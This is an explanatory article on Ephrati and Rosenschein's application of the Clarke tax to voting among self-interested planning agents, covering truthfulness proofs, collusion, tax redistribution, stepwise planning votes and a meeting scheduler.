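# Ephrati and Rosenschein on voting and the Clarke tax in multiagent planning

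## The problem of honest voting and how the Clarke tax solves it

The Clarke tax is a charge on voters that removes the incentive to vote dishonestly. The economist Edward Clarke proposed it in 1971 for decisions about public goods, such as a bridge that a whole community pays for and uses. Between 1991 and 1996, Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published a series of papers applying it to computer programs called agents. These agents pursue separate goals in a shared world, so they need a joint plan. They can bargain until they agree, but Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed that they vote instead and pay the tax.

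### Negotiation as a way of finding out preferences

Distributed artificial intelligence, the branch of AI in which several programs work on connected problems, began with programs that help one another. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) complained that virtually everyone gave the agents identical or at least non-conflicting goals, so that each would hand over data and carry out tasks on request. They named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and listed cases that it does not fit. Vehicles from two allied armies may meet while on different missions. An automated secretary that works with another secretary to schedule a meeting has to stand up for its owner's wishes.

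When different people build the agents, nobody can order all of them to be helpful. In *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) explain that the designers of the environment can still set the rules of an encounter, and each builder then programs an agent however he likes with those rules in mind. The designers must therefore plan for self-interested agents, which act for their own goals and will misreport those goals if doing so benefits them.

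Around 1990, the standard way for such agents to reach agreement was negotiation. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's version, each agent announces the set of joint moves it would accept. A move that appears in every agent's set is a possible deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. The resulting deal binds every agent.

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, asked what purpose negotiation serves. Suppose that agents have to choose one item from a list, and that each agent assigns every item a worth, a number in units that can also be used for payments. Suppose also that there is a settled criterion for the best choice, such as the highest social welfare (the sum of the worths). Anyone who knew all the worths could then compute the best choice. Negotiation reveals the worths through offers and refusals, so another way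 of learning them would make negotiation less necessary.

The argument assumes that preferences stay fixed while the agents talk, a limit the paper notes in a footnote. Talking may change what an agent wants, because the agent can learn something about the world from another's offer, and a vote cannot do this. Voting alone also doesn't prevent dishonesty, since a program that would bluff in bargaining will bluff in a vote too.

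### Why ordinary votes and plain bids fail

Voters have reason to misreport under most familiar voting rules. The computer scientist Noam Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, gives the everyday case: a voter who likes a best, b next and c least, and who knows that the others detest a, does better to vote for b. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no clever rule gets rid of the problem. Take any rule that turns the voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a single winner, and under which each alternative wins for at least some rankings. If no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, with one fixed voter whose favourite always wins. (With two alternatives there is no difficulty. Majority voting is honest and nobody's dictatorship.)

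The theorem assumes that a voting rule uses only rankings and that a voter may hold any ranking. Payments change both assumptions. They provide, as Nisan puts it, a yardstick for how much a voter prefers one alternative to another. They also make each outcome a pair, consisting of an alternative and a sum to pay. Since nobody prefers to pay more for the same alternative, many conceivable rankings of these pairs never occur, and the theorem no longer applies.

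The obvious way to charge voters, which Ephrati and Rosenschein call sealed bidding, does not ensure honest voting, however. Each voter bids an amount, positive or negative, for every alternative, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Voters who bid a positive amount for the winner pay it, and some of the money goes to those who bid a negative amount. Their paper has an example with five agents, a1 to a5, and three possible states of the world, s1 to s3, that can be used to test both this rule and the tax.

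| Agent | Worth of s1 | Worth of s2 | Worth of s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 27 | −33 | 6 |
| a2 | −36 | 12 | 24 |
| a3 | −9 | 24 | −15 |
| a4 | −18 | −15 | 33 |
| a5 | 17 | 2 | −19 |
| Total | −19 | −10 | 29 |

With honest bids s3 wins, and a4 gains nothing because it pays 33 for something worth 33 to it. If a4 had bid 0 for s3 and kept its other bids, s3 would have finished at −4, still ahead of −10 and −19, and a4 would have had its favourite without paying. a2 has the same incentive, since s3 would also win without a2's bid of 24. But if both bid 0, the total for s3 drops to −28 and s2 wins, which is worth 39 less to the group. This is the free-rider problem, in which each agent leaves the paying to others. According to Ephrati and Rosenschein, economists thought for many years that it was unsolvable.

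### The tax

Clarke's solution keeps the bids but changes what the voters pay. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains it with three voters and two options. Voter 1 would give $30 to have option A instead of B, voter 3 would give $40 for the same, and voter 2 would give $60 to have B. Option A wins by 70 to 60. Without voter 1, B would have won by 60 to 40, so voter 1 pays the difference of $20. Without voter 3, B would have won by 60 to 30, so voter 3 pays $30. Voter 2 pays nothing because his vote didn't change the result. In effect, each voter can either leave the result as it would be without him and pay nothing, or change it and pay the net loss that the others report.

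In general form, let O(k) be the total that all the agents except one declare for alternative k. The rule chooses the alternative c with the highest total of declared worths, everybody's included. The remaining agent then pays

tax = (highest value of O over all alternatives) − O(c).

The first term is the best the others could have had without this agent, and the second is what they get with it. The tax is therefore never negative, and it is zero for any agent whose vote leaves the result unchanged. Applied to the five agents, the formula gives these charges:

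| Agent | Others' totals for s1, s2, s3 | Winner without the agent | Tax | Worth of s3 minus tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −46, 23, 23 | s2 and s3 tie | 0 | 6 |
| a2 | 17, −22, 5 | s1 | 17 − 5 = 12 | 12 |
| a3 | −10, −34, 44 | s3 | 0 | −15 |
| a4 | −1, 5, −4 | s2 | 5 − (−4) = 9 | 24 |
| a5 | −36, −12, 48 | s3 | 0 | −19 |

Under the Clarke tax, the two agents that free-ride under sealed bidding gain nothing by doing so. a4 can avoid its tax of 9 only by letting s2 win, which is worth −15 to it, whereas honesty leaves it with 24 after the tax. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If a5 adds 100 to its bid for s1, s1 wins with 81. The other agents would have had a total of 48 without a5 and now have −36, so a5 owes a tax of 84 for an outcome worth 17 to it. That leaves a5 with −67, compared with −19 if it had been honest.

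The proof that this holds for any numbers takes a few lines. Fix what the others declare, whether honest or not, and let v(k) be the agent's true worth for k. If the rule chooses c, the agent ends up with

v(c) − tax = [v(c) + O(c)] − (highest value of O).

The agent cannot influence the last term, so it wants the rule to choose the alternative with the highest v + O. The rule chooses the alternative with the highest d + O, where d is the worth the agent declares for each alternative. If the agent declares its true worths, d equals v, and the rule picks the alternative with the highest v + O, so no false declaration can leave the agent better off after tax.

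Honesty is thus a dominant strategy, one that is best for an agent whatever the others do, and the procedure is non-manipulable, at least by agents acting alone. The 1991 paper leaves the proof to a technical report, but Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote it out in 1994 in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*. They define a dominant strategy there as a strictly best one, but the proof shows only that honesty never does worse than a lie. Often the two do equally well, and a3, for example, could declare many false numbers without changing its result. They also point to a practical advantage for software, which is that an agent can skip the computation needed to guess at the other agents' preferences and tactics, since it has nothing to gain from it.

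Tideman and Tullock trace Clarke's idea back to William Vickrey, who described a similar scheme for private goods in 1961, and credit Theodore Groves with discovering it independently. They blame the slow reception of Clarke's papers partly on his difficult writing style. Economists now call this family of schemes the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. All of them choose the alternative with the highest total and charge each agent an amount that does not depend on its own report, minus O(c). In Clarke's version, that amount is the highest value of O. Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, applies the same formula to the sale of one object.

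The proof depends on conditions that are easy to miss, and each of them matters for planning programs. First, the list of alternatives must not depend on the preferences that agents report. An agent that can influence which alternatives appear on the ballot may gain by doing so, even if it cannot gain by lying in the vote itself.

Second, worth and tax must be in the same currency, so that a tax of 10 cancels exactly 10 units of worth. Tideman and Tullock show how this can fail even with money. A voter might pay $22 to move from C to B and $32 to move from B to A, but only $50 to move from C to A, because the first payment leaves him with less money for the second. Assigning each option a single number cannot capture this difference. The tax money must also go to someone outside the vote, since an agent who received a share of the others' taxes would have a reason to drive them up.

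The last condition is that the rule finds the alternative with the highest total. If there are too many alternatives to check and the program picks one that is good but not the best, an honest report may lead to an outcome that is not the agent's best, and a false report might lead to a better one.

### Agents that collude

The proof holds the other agents' declarations fixed, so it does not rule out manipulation by two agents who change theirs together. Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge this at the end of the 1991 paper and leave the remedy to future work. They give no example, but readers can construct one from their table.

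If a1 and a5, the two agents that like s1, each add 100 to their bids for it, its total rises to 181 and it wins. Neither agent owes any tax, because the other's exaggeration is enough to make s1 win. Without a1 the totals are 54, 23 and 23, and without a5 they are 64, −12 and 48. Agent a1 gains 21 and a5 gains 36, while the true social welfare falls from 29 to −19 and no agent pays any tax.

Adjusting the tax cannot prevent coalitions from manipulating the vote. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no mechanism can always choose the efficient decision, make honesty a dominant strategy for individual agents, and also resist manipulation by coalitions. This holds for any given coalition size. The exception is when the designer knows in advance which agents have joined forces and can treat each coalition as one voter.

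Collusion is risky for the colluders. In Green and Laffont's example, a project is worth −3 to one person and +1 to each of two others. If the two supporters both claim +3, the project goes ahead and neither pays. But if they have misjudged the opponent, whose figure is really −5, each of them owes 2 for a project worth 1. Each colluder is also tempted to stay honest and let the other lie. If a1 exaggerates and a5 stays honest, s1 still wins with 81, so a5 gets the outcome it wanted without paying, while a1 owes a tax of 69 for an outcome worth 27.

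In a laboratory study, *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012) had groups make decisions under Clarke's rule, which economists also call the pivotal mechanism. All the participants knew one another's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. The experimenters found little tacit collusion. Collusion took hold only when they allowed members of a subgroup to communicate. The result offers little reassurance about software agents that routinely exchange messages.

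Green and Laffont also show that the expected gain from cheating shrinks as the population grows. Under their statistical assumptions, the chance that any fairly small coalition can secure a worthwhile gain for each member goes to zero. This result concerns large electorates and may not help a handful of robots making a joint plan. Their situation is closer to the five-agent table, where two agents were enough to collude successfully.

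### Agents that lose by voting

The table also shows that agents can lose even when no one cheats. Two of them, a3 and a5, vote honestly and pay no tax, but end up with −15 and −19. Yet Ephrati and colleagues list individual rationality, which means that an agent can only gain by taking part, among the merits of the tax, and the abstract of the 1996 article repeats the claim.

Whether the claim is true depends on whether an agent that abstains must still accept the group's decision. If it must, the claim holds, because abstaining amounts to declaring the same worth for every option, and honesty does at least as well as any other declaration. Agent a2 ends with 12 if it votes and −36 if it abstains, and a4 ends with 24 rather than −15. Voting makes no difference to a3 and a5, since s3 wins with or without them. Tideman and Tullock adopt this reading when they describe the voter's position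 as an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention".

If an agent can walk away and end at zero, a3 and a5 should do so. Keeping every agent in therefore requires a further condition. Nisan proves that no honest agent ends below zero if all worths are zero or more, and Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, state the same condition for agents that learn. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, *The VCG Mechanism*, define two relevant properties: removing an agent must never add to the options, and there must be no negative externalities. The second property does not hold in the table, because the other four agents would choose s3 without a5, and s3 harms a5.

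The 1994 paper reprints the five-agent table with 36 added to every number, so that none is negative. For any given set of voters, this raises every option's total equally, so s3 still wins and the taxes are still 12 and 9. But a3 now finishes at 21 and a5 at 17, so both appear to profit from the vote, although the change has made no one better off. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only if zero is what the agent would really get by staying out.

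The group also cannot simply compensate those who lose a vote. Tideman and Tullock consider a vote to demolish one person's house and turn the site into a park. If the others value the park more than the owner values the house, the house is demolished. If the group offered to cover whatever loss the owner declared, he would declare a larger one. They suggest limiting what can be put to a vote, for instance by barring proposals to take property without reasonable compensation.

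## The 1991 proposal: agents vote on future states of the world

In the economists' examples, the options are already listed when voting starts, but agents that plan together have to come up with their own. They also have to work out what each option is worth to them, find someone outside the vote to receive the tax, and carry out whatever they decide. Ephrati and Rosenschein addressed these problems in a paper they presented at the National Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Anaheim in July 1991.

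### The procedure and an example

In their model, agents can change the world through actions, and every action has a cost. Each agent has a goal, a set of conditions that it wants to be true. The agents declare their goals to a program called the generator, which lists candidate states, the possible future states of the world that the agents will vote on. Each agent works out how much each candidate is worth to it and declares these numbers as its vote. The state with the highest total wins. Agents whose votes changed the result pay the Clarke tax, and the group shares the work of bringing about the winning state.

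The paper's example uses the blocks world, a standard planning test in which agents move blocks between positions. There are four blocks (B, G, R and W) and four positions, and every move costs 1. A block counts as being at a position if it is anywhere in the stack there. The three agents have these goals:

- a1 wants G at position 3 and W at position 2.
- a2 wants W on G and R on W.
- a3 wants B on W and W at position 3.

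No two of these goals can be true at once. From the starting state, a1 would need two moves to reach its goal, a2 three and a3 four. In the example, each goal's value equals that number of moves.

The agents vote on six states, of which four matter here. In s1, W is at position 2 with R on top of it, and G is at position 3 on top of B, which satisfies a1. The other three states have W on G at position 3. R is on W in s2, which satisfies a2, and B is on W in s4, which satisfies a3. In s3 nothing is on W, so no agent's goal is complete, but each agent could complete its own with one more move.

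### Three ways of computing worth

The result depends on how the agents turn a goal into numbers, and Ephrati and Rosenschein compare three methods. Each cell below gives a state's worth to a1, a2 and a3, followed by the total.

| State | All-or-nothing | Partial satisfaction | Future cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2, 0, 0 (total 2) | 2, 1.5, 0 (total 3.5) | 2, 0, −1 (total 1) |
| s2 | 0, 3, 0 (total 3) | 1, 3, 2 (total 6) | 0, 3, 2 (total 5) |
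| s3 | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 1, 1.5, 2 (total 4.5) | 1, 2, 3 (total 6) |
| s4 | 0, 0, 4 (total 4) | 1, 1.5, 4 (total 6.5) | 0, 1, 4 (total 5) |

Under the all-or-nothing method, an agent gives the full value of its goal to every state that satisfies the goal and zero to the rest. State s4 wins. Agent a3 pays a tax of 3 because s2, which is worth 3 to the others, would have won without a3's vote. The method leaves no room for compromise, so the agent with the most valuable goal wins unless some state satisfies several agents.

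With partial satisfaction, each condition in a goal is worth an equal share of the goal's value. State s4 wins again, but a3 now pays a tax of only 1.5, since s4 also gives the other two agents part of what they want. This method can mislead an agent about its own interests. For example, a2 values s1 at 1.5 because R is on W there, as it wants. But a2 also wants W on G, and it would have to take R off W first to get that.

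The future-cost method avoids this mistake by defining a state's worth to an agent as the value of the agent's goal minus the number of moves it would still need from that state. The starting state is therefore worth 0 to everyone, and s1 is worth −1 to a3, which would need five moves from there instead of four. The compromise s3 now wins, and nobody pays any tax, though this depends on ties. Without a1, s3 would tie with s2 and s4 at 5. Without a2 it would tie with s4, and without a3 with s2.

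Ephrati and Rosenschein consider the future-cost result fair in a sense, because all the agents end up about equally far from their goals. But designers cannot guarantee this fairness just by choosing that method. Under the tax, an agent that cares only about its complete goal will report all-or-nothing numbers whatever the others do. If a3 is such an agent and the other two count moves, s4 wins by 5 to 3 and a3 pays a tax of 2. This leaves a3 with a net gain of 2, whereas s3 would have been worth nothing to it.

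### Drawing up the list of candidates

The generator pools all the declared conditions, which usually contradict one another, and looks for maximal consistent sets. The conditions in such a set can all hold together, but adding any other condition from the pool would create a contradiction. Each set describes a candidate state. The generator detects contradictions using simple axioms, such as the rule that a block cannot be at two positions. It can also remove plainly inferior states such as s5, because every agent is at least as close to its goal in s4 and a1 is closer.

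A generator that knew how the agents compute worth could pick the best state itself, without a vote. Ephrati and Rosenschein warn that agents would then have a reason to declare false goals. Suppose a1 falsely claims that it also wants G on B and R on W, which are both true in s1. They calculate that the generator would then choose s1, which is worth 2 to a1, instead of s3, which is worth 1. This generator relies on the agents' declared goals and does not charge them for distorting the result.

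They argue that an agent "cannot hope to improve on his utility" by lying to the generator if a taxed vote follows. If it declares its true goal, at least one candidate state will satisfy that goal completely. If it adds false conditions, it may block a compromise that it would have liked or put states on the list that suit the others better. If it leaves out true conditions, the list may contain no state that satisfies its goal.

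A lie might backfire for these reasons, but one can work in the blocks world because s3 is not a maximal consistent set. The generator could add either "R on W" or "B on W" to s3's conditions, which gives s2 or s4. If the generator follows the definition strictly and the agents are honest, s3 never reaches the ballot. States s2 and s4 then tie at 5, and both are worth nothing to a1.

Suppose a1 falsely declares that it also wants R and B to stay where they are in s3. While they stay there, neither can sit on W, so s3 becomes a maximal set and the generator has to list it. It then wins with 6, and a1 gains 1 without paying tax. The lie also helps the other agents, since after tax a2 goes from 1 to 2 and a3 from 2 to 3.

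Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, explained why such lies arise. VCG payments tie an agent's interest to the total welfare, so the agent lies only to help a program that would otherwise miss the best outcome, as a1 does by getting s3 listed. For auctions of many items, they proved that, leaving aside some unreasonable programs, agents can be relied on to be honest only if the program finds the true optimum. Designers' remaining option is to restrict the range of outcomes beforehand and optimise perfectly within it.

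Their result assumes a fixed range, but in the 1991 procedure the range depends on the goals that agents declare. This also makes less helpful lies possible. For example, an agent could lower its own tax by keeping the others' best state off the list. Designers can prevent this by fixing the list before anyone declares a goal, but the list may then lack the compromises that the generator was meant to find.

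Nisan and Ronen suggest another remedy, the second-chance mechanism. Each agent reports its true worths and may also submit an appeal, an alternative input for the program to try. The program keeps whichever result has the highest declared welfare. In the blocks world, this would let a1 ask for s3 openly. Ephrati and Rosenschein moved on to procedures that need no fixed list.

### Where the tax goes

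The general theory requires that the group not keep the tax, and the blocks world shows why. Suppose the agents use future cost and split all the tax equally. If a1 is honest, s3 wins, there is no tax to split, and a1 gains 1. If a1 declares 5, 0, −2 and 0 for s1 to s4, the totals become 4, 5, 3 and 5. Ephrati and Rosenschein let s2 win the tie. Without a2's vote, s1 and s4 would each total 4 and s2 would total 2, so a2 pays 2. Without a3's vote, s1 would total 5 and s2 would total 3, so a3 also pays 2. State s2 is worth nothing to a1, but a1 receives a third of the tax, 1.33, which is more than the 1 it gains by being honest. If s4 wins the tie, a3 alone pays 4 and a1 receives the same share.

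Economists worried less about this waste because they had large electorates in mind. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all the citizens of the United States voted on the federal budget, the total Clarke tax would be around $2,000. They also thought that with more than about a hundred voters, the revenue could be returned to them in equal shares with little harm to honesty. With three agents, the tax can be large. Under the all-or-nothing method, a3 gives up 3 of the 4 units it wins.

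Ephrati and Rosenschein propose to pay the tax to agents outside the vote. They divide the society into separate voting groups, plus one group of agents with no stake in any decision. Whoever owes tax in one group pays it in equal parts to all the agents outside that group, or to one of them at random. This keeps voting honest as long as an agent's vote has no effect on the taxes that other groups pay. Tideman and Tullock had mentioned a similar idea in a footnote, where they described pairs of communities exchanging their surplus revenue.

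Dividing the agents into groups is difficult. Agents with conflicting interests belong in the same group because they have something to decide together, but conflict can be defined in several ways. In Ephrati and Rosenschein's example with six agents, grouping those whose goals involve the same blocks gives three groups, while grouping by shared or contradictory conditions gives four. Grouping agents whose plans have moves in common gives two. If the timing of moves also matters, all six agents end up in one group, and nobody is left outside it to receive the tax. The remedy therefore works best where agents hardly affect one another, which is also where they least need a joint plan.

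Small groups also keep the tax high, because one vote is more likely to decide the result. Since the groups depend on declared goals, an agent might declare a false goal to get into a convenient group, for example among the agents that only receive money.

An agent can record its tax as a debt and repay it later by doing things that further other agents' goals. The agents then need no explicit common currency, but someone has to keep track of the debts.

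### Returning part of the tax

Later researchers found that a group can sometimes keep much of the tax without giving agents a reason to lie. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006) proposed a simple rule for this. For each agent, the rule calculates the smallest total tax the group could have paid across all the declarations that agent might have made, then refunds the agent one nth of that amount, where n is the number of agents. An agent cannot change its refund by lying, because the calculation ignores its own declaration. The refunds never add up to more than the tax.

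The rule works best for all-or-nothing votes, where each outcome benefits a single agent. In the blocks world, the smallest possible tax for each agent is then the second-highest value among the other two agents' goals, which is 3 for a1 and 2 for each of the others. The refunds are therefore 1, 0.67 and 0.67, and only 0.67 of the tax of 3 that a3 pays is wasted. In Cavallo's example, with four agents whose values are 10, 8, 5 and 4, the rule returns 6.5 of a tax of 8.

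The refund depends on knowing in advance what worths agents can have. If an agent can attach any number to any state, it can always declare numbers that make everybody's tax zero, so the smallest possible tax and the refund are both zero. Cavallo proved that in this case no other rule does better if it always picks the best outcome, makes honesty a dominant strategy, never runs a deficit and never leaves an agent worse off for taking part. Agents that use future cost fall between the two cases, because the number of moves in a plan limits their worths.

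In *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, Guo and Conitzer (2009) looked for the rule that wastes the least under the most unfavourable bids. Votes on shared projects, which resemble joint plans more closely than auctions do, proved harder. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) proved that for a yes-or-no decision on a project, the worst-case loss approaches zero as the number of agents grows. The best earlier guarantee without limits on the precision of the reports was close to half of the possible welfare. Guo's method estimates each agent's missing report from the other agents' reports, then estimates the error in that estimate, and so on.

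However, the loss falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/log log n, and log log n is only about 3 for a billion agents. With three agents, the best possible guarantee is two thirds of the welfare. Under Guo's rule, individual agents can also lose by taking part.

Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, studied voting rules for three or more options that treat all options alike, don't use chance and make honesty a dominant strategy. They proved that if the payments always add up to zero, so that no money is wasted, at least one agent must be a "sink", whose preferences the rule ignores and who receives the leftover money. In the all-or-nothing vote, if a1 were the sink, s4 would still win, the group would still get 4, and a3 would pay its 3 to a1. If a3 were the sink, s2 would win and the group would get 3.

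Giving up the guarantee of the best outcome can be worthwhile if it avoids wasting the tax. Faltings, Faratin and Rodriguez (2005) tested such a scheme in *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice*. On randomly generated problems, the scheme left the agents significantly better off overall than the VCG tax did.

### Sharing the work

Once the agents have chosen a state, they still have to build it. Ephrati and Rosenschein point out that giving more of this work to the agents that want the state more destroys the incentive to be honest, even though it seems fair. Suppose that s3 takes three moves and that the agents share them in proportion to their declared worths of 1, 2 and 3. a3's share is then 1.5 moves. If a3 lowers its declared worth for every state by 1, the same state wins and all the taxes stay the same, but its share drops to 1.2 moves.

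The agents could also vote on the division of labour, with each option combining a state and a way of sharing the work. This makes the ballot very long, since three moves and three agents give 27 possible assignments for a single state. If each move costs the same whichever agent makes it, all 27 assignments receive the same total and tie.

Ephrati and Rosenschein consider it fairer to base the shares on how far the state satisfies each agent's declared goal, but they show that this fails too. An agent can declare a goal that gets it into the voting group but is far from what it expects the group to choose. It can then vote according to its real wishes and do little or none of the work, because the chosen state hardly matches its declared goal. This is another case in which an agent gains by lying to the generator, contrary to their earlier argument.

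The remaining option is for the designers to fix the division in advance, most simply as equal shares. That is safe, but it can make a compromise unattractive. Since a3 needs four moves from the start and only one from s3, reaching s3 must take at least three moves. Split equally, that is at least one move per agent, and s3 is worth exactly one move to a1.

The three agents cannot all complete their goals from s3 either, because the goals conflict. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest a coin toss to decide who continues, and say that an agent may do better this way than under a lottery at the start to pick one agent to pursue its own goal. In their example no agent does better, at least if only a completed goal counts and each agent has an equal chance. After its one move of shared work, a3 has one chance in three of making another move to gain 4, so on average it breaks even, while a2 loses a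 third of a move and a1 loses two thirds. With a lottery at the start, all three break even, since the winner uses exactly as many moves as its goal is worth.

### Debts that nobody enforces

Ephrati and Rosenschein had not yet implemented the mechanism in 1991. Besides coalitions, they left open how to form voting groups step by step and how to make agents pay their debts. They wondered whether an agent might keep joining new voting groups to avoid paying.

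The tax gives agents a reason to be honest only if it is enforced. In the future-cost vote, a1 can declare that s1 is worth 100 and get its complete goal, which is worth 2 to it. It then owes a tax of 6, because the others get −1 from s1 and could have had 5. Paying the tax would leave a1 with −4, compared with 1 if it had been honest, but if it never pays, it keeps the 2.

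## 1992 to 1996: step-by-step plans, privacy and a meeting scheduler

The 1991 procedure requires every agent to declare its whole goal to the generator and then report how much it values each candidate state. A single program counts the votes. Ephrati and Rosenschein spent the next five years trying to remove these defects, and they supported the new versions with proofs and small worked examples.

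### Secrecy, vote counting and unequal influence

In *Reaching Agreement through Partial Revelation of Preferences* (1992), Ephrati and Rosenschein looked for a way to let agents keep some of their preferences private and still arrive at the best choice for the group. In *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993), they proposed several schemes in which the agents share the counting of votes. A single counter sees every ballot and can become a bottleneck, and no vote can take place if it fails. With shared counting, fewer agents learn how any one agent voted. The agents can share the counting because the result and the taxes depend only on totals. To work out an agent's tax, nobody needs to know what each of the others contributed to the sum O(k). But an agent that counts votes could miscount them, a problem that later researchers took up.

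Some groups may want certain agents to have more say than others. The rule for this goes back to Good's *Justice in voting by demand revelation* (1977), as Ephrati and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent i has a positive number z_i. The vote counter divides the agent's declared worths by z_i before adding up the votes, and multiplies the agent's tax by z_i. An agent with a smaller z_i therefore has more influence.

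In the all-or-nothing vote in the blocks world, a1, a2 and a3 value their own states at 2, 3 and 4, so a3's state wins. If a2 has a z of ½, its 3 counts as 6 and its state, s2, wins instead. The others lose 4, but a2 pays a tax of only 2, half that loss, and gains 1. If a2 had to pay the full 4 for a state worth 3 to it, it would do better to hide its preference.

The proof is the one for equal votes with v/z in place of v, since the agent ends up with

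v(c) − z × [(highest value of O) − O(c)] = z × [v(c)/z + O(c)] − z × (highest value of O).

But the group no longer maximises social welfare. In the example, it gets a state worth 3 when it could have had one worth 4.

### Building a plan one vote at a time

Ephrati and Rosenschein did away with the generator in *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus* (1993). Each agent first makes a private plan for reaching its own goal. The plan implies constraints, which are conditions that must hold along the way or at the end. The agents then work in rounds:

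1. Each agent reveals the next constraints from its private plan.
2. The agents combine constraints that can hold together into candidate sets, which extend the joint plan they have so far.
3. They vote on each set, and the winner becomes the next state in the joint plan.
4. They stop when the new sets would lower social welfare.

In an earlier version of the work, *Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare* (1994), Ephrati and Rosenschein point out that this way agents need not reveal all their preferences, and nobody has to list the possible final states before the vote.

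The 1991 blocks world illustrates the second advantage. Suppose that a1 begins by revealing "G at position 3", a2 "W on G" and a3 "W at position 3". Together these constraints describe s3, the compromise that a strict reading of the generator's definition leaves out. If the agents count moves, s3 is worth 6. In the next round, a2 adds "R on W", which leads to s2, and a3 adds "B on W", which leads to s4. The remaining constraint from a1, "W at position 2", contradicts what the agents have already agreed. Both new sets lower social welfare to 5, so the search stops at s3.

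How agents value an unfinished plan determines whether it is safe to stop there. An agent that cares only about its complete goal may place no value on a half-finished plan, so the total can fall in one round and recover in the next. The danger is smaller if agents vote on what they expect to gain in the end.

Combining constraints is also harder than the example suggests, because many of them are temporary. *Divide and Conquer in Multi-agent Planning* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1994) describes a related planner for agents that share a goal and so have no reason to lie. In the paper's example, three agents build an arch. The first plans the left column, the second the right column and the third the top. The second needs position 3 to be empty so that it can stand a block there. The plan therefore includes "position 3 is empty" and later "the block is at position 3", although the two contradict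 each other.

The first agent's private plan would put a spare block at position 3. The agents avoid this clash by declaring conditions instead of moves. The first agent declares only that the block it needs must be clear, and the joint plan puts the spare block elsewhere. The joint plan costs 19, while the separate plans add up to 23, because the second and third agents both need the same block out of the way.

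This worked because the temporary constraints happened to fit into a sensible order. Ephrati and Rosenschein admit in *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus* that there is no general way to combine such constraints.

### Honesty in a series of votes

Ephrati and Rosenschein introduced the stepwise Clarke tax to keep self-interested agents honest during the search. The agents vote in every round but pay the tax only after the last one. Until then, nobody knows how the earlier votes have helped or hurt anyone, since the plan only passes through the intermediate states. Ephrati and Rosenschein proved that telling the truth is an agent's best strategy at every step under this tax.

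For a single round, this is Clarke's original result. A series of rounds is more complicated because each vote affects what the agents can vote on next, and agents can react to earlier votes.

Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2007), in *Sequential mechanism design*, studied a single vote in which players declare their values in turn and can react to the declarations they have already heard. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but there are others. In one example, a project's cost of 300 is split equally among players A, B and C, who value it at 60, 70 and 250. The values add up to more than the cost, so the project goes ahead. C pays a tax of 70 because the project leaves A 40 and B 30 worse off.

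If A speaks last, the values that B and C have declared together already exceed the cost, so A can declare 300 instead of 60 without changing the decision or its own result. C's tax then drops to zero, because the project would go ahead even without C. If all the players declare 300 whenever they see that the project is certain, all the taxes disappear in four of the six possible speaking orders.

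This setting differs from the 1993 planner, where the agents make a series of decisions, so it does not refute the theorem, but it does reveal a gap. Suppose that C values the project at only 150, as in another of the paper's examples, and speaks first. The true values add up to 280, so the project should not go ahead. If C is honest, the project is rejected and C gains nothing. If C declares 300, the project looks certain to go ahead, so A and B follow the strategy above and declare 300 too. C then gains 50 and pays no tax, while the group as a whole loses 20.

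The lie would have failed if A and B had declared their true values, because C would then have paid a tax of 70. A dominant strategy is best against any fixed set of declarations, but here C's lie changes what the others declare. Even if honesty is provably best at each step, an early vote in a long plan could influence later votes in the same way.

### The meeting scheduler

In 1994 Ephrati and Rosenschein, together with Gilad Zlotkin, applied the tax to office meetings. They also presented the scheduler at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, under the title *Meet your destiny* (1994). Users rate the possible times in convenience points, an artificial currency that serves for both votes and taxes. The time with the highest total wins. In the main example, three users have to meet the next day:

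| User | Morning | Mid-day | Evening | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| u3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | |

Mid-day wins. Without u2, the meeting would have been in the morning, which is worth 3 points more than mid-day to the other two together, so u2 pays 3. Without u3, it would have been in the evening, so u3 pays 1. If there were no tax, u3 could get the morning by declaring (7, 0, 0). With the tax, u3 would pay 5 points for this lie and have a net gain of 2, compared with 3 for honesty.

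The scheduler maximises the sum of the ratings. Ephrati and colleagues accept that the result can be unequal, and would rather give two users 0 and 11 points of convenience than 5 each. They also claim that the winning time would beat every other in a pairwise vote, but this is true only if that vote adds up points instead of counting voters. If two users prefer the morning by 1 point each and a third prefers the evening by 5, the scheduler picks the evening, although a majority would vote for the morning.

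They compare three designs, which differ in what the users rate:

| Design | What users rate | Computation grows with | Privacy, according to the authors | Users' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-oriented | Each time slot, once for all meetings | Number of slots | None | Over times only |
| Meeting-oriented | Each slot, separately for each meeting | Slots × meetings | Protected | Over the time of each meeting |
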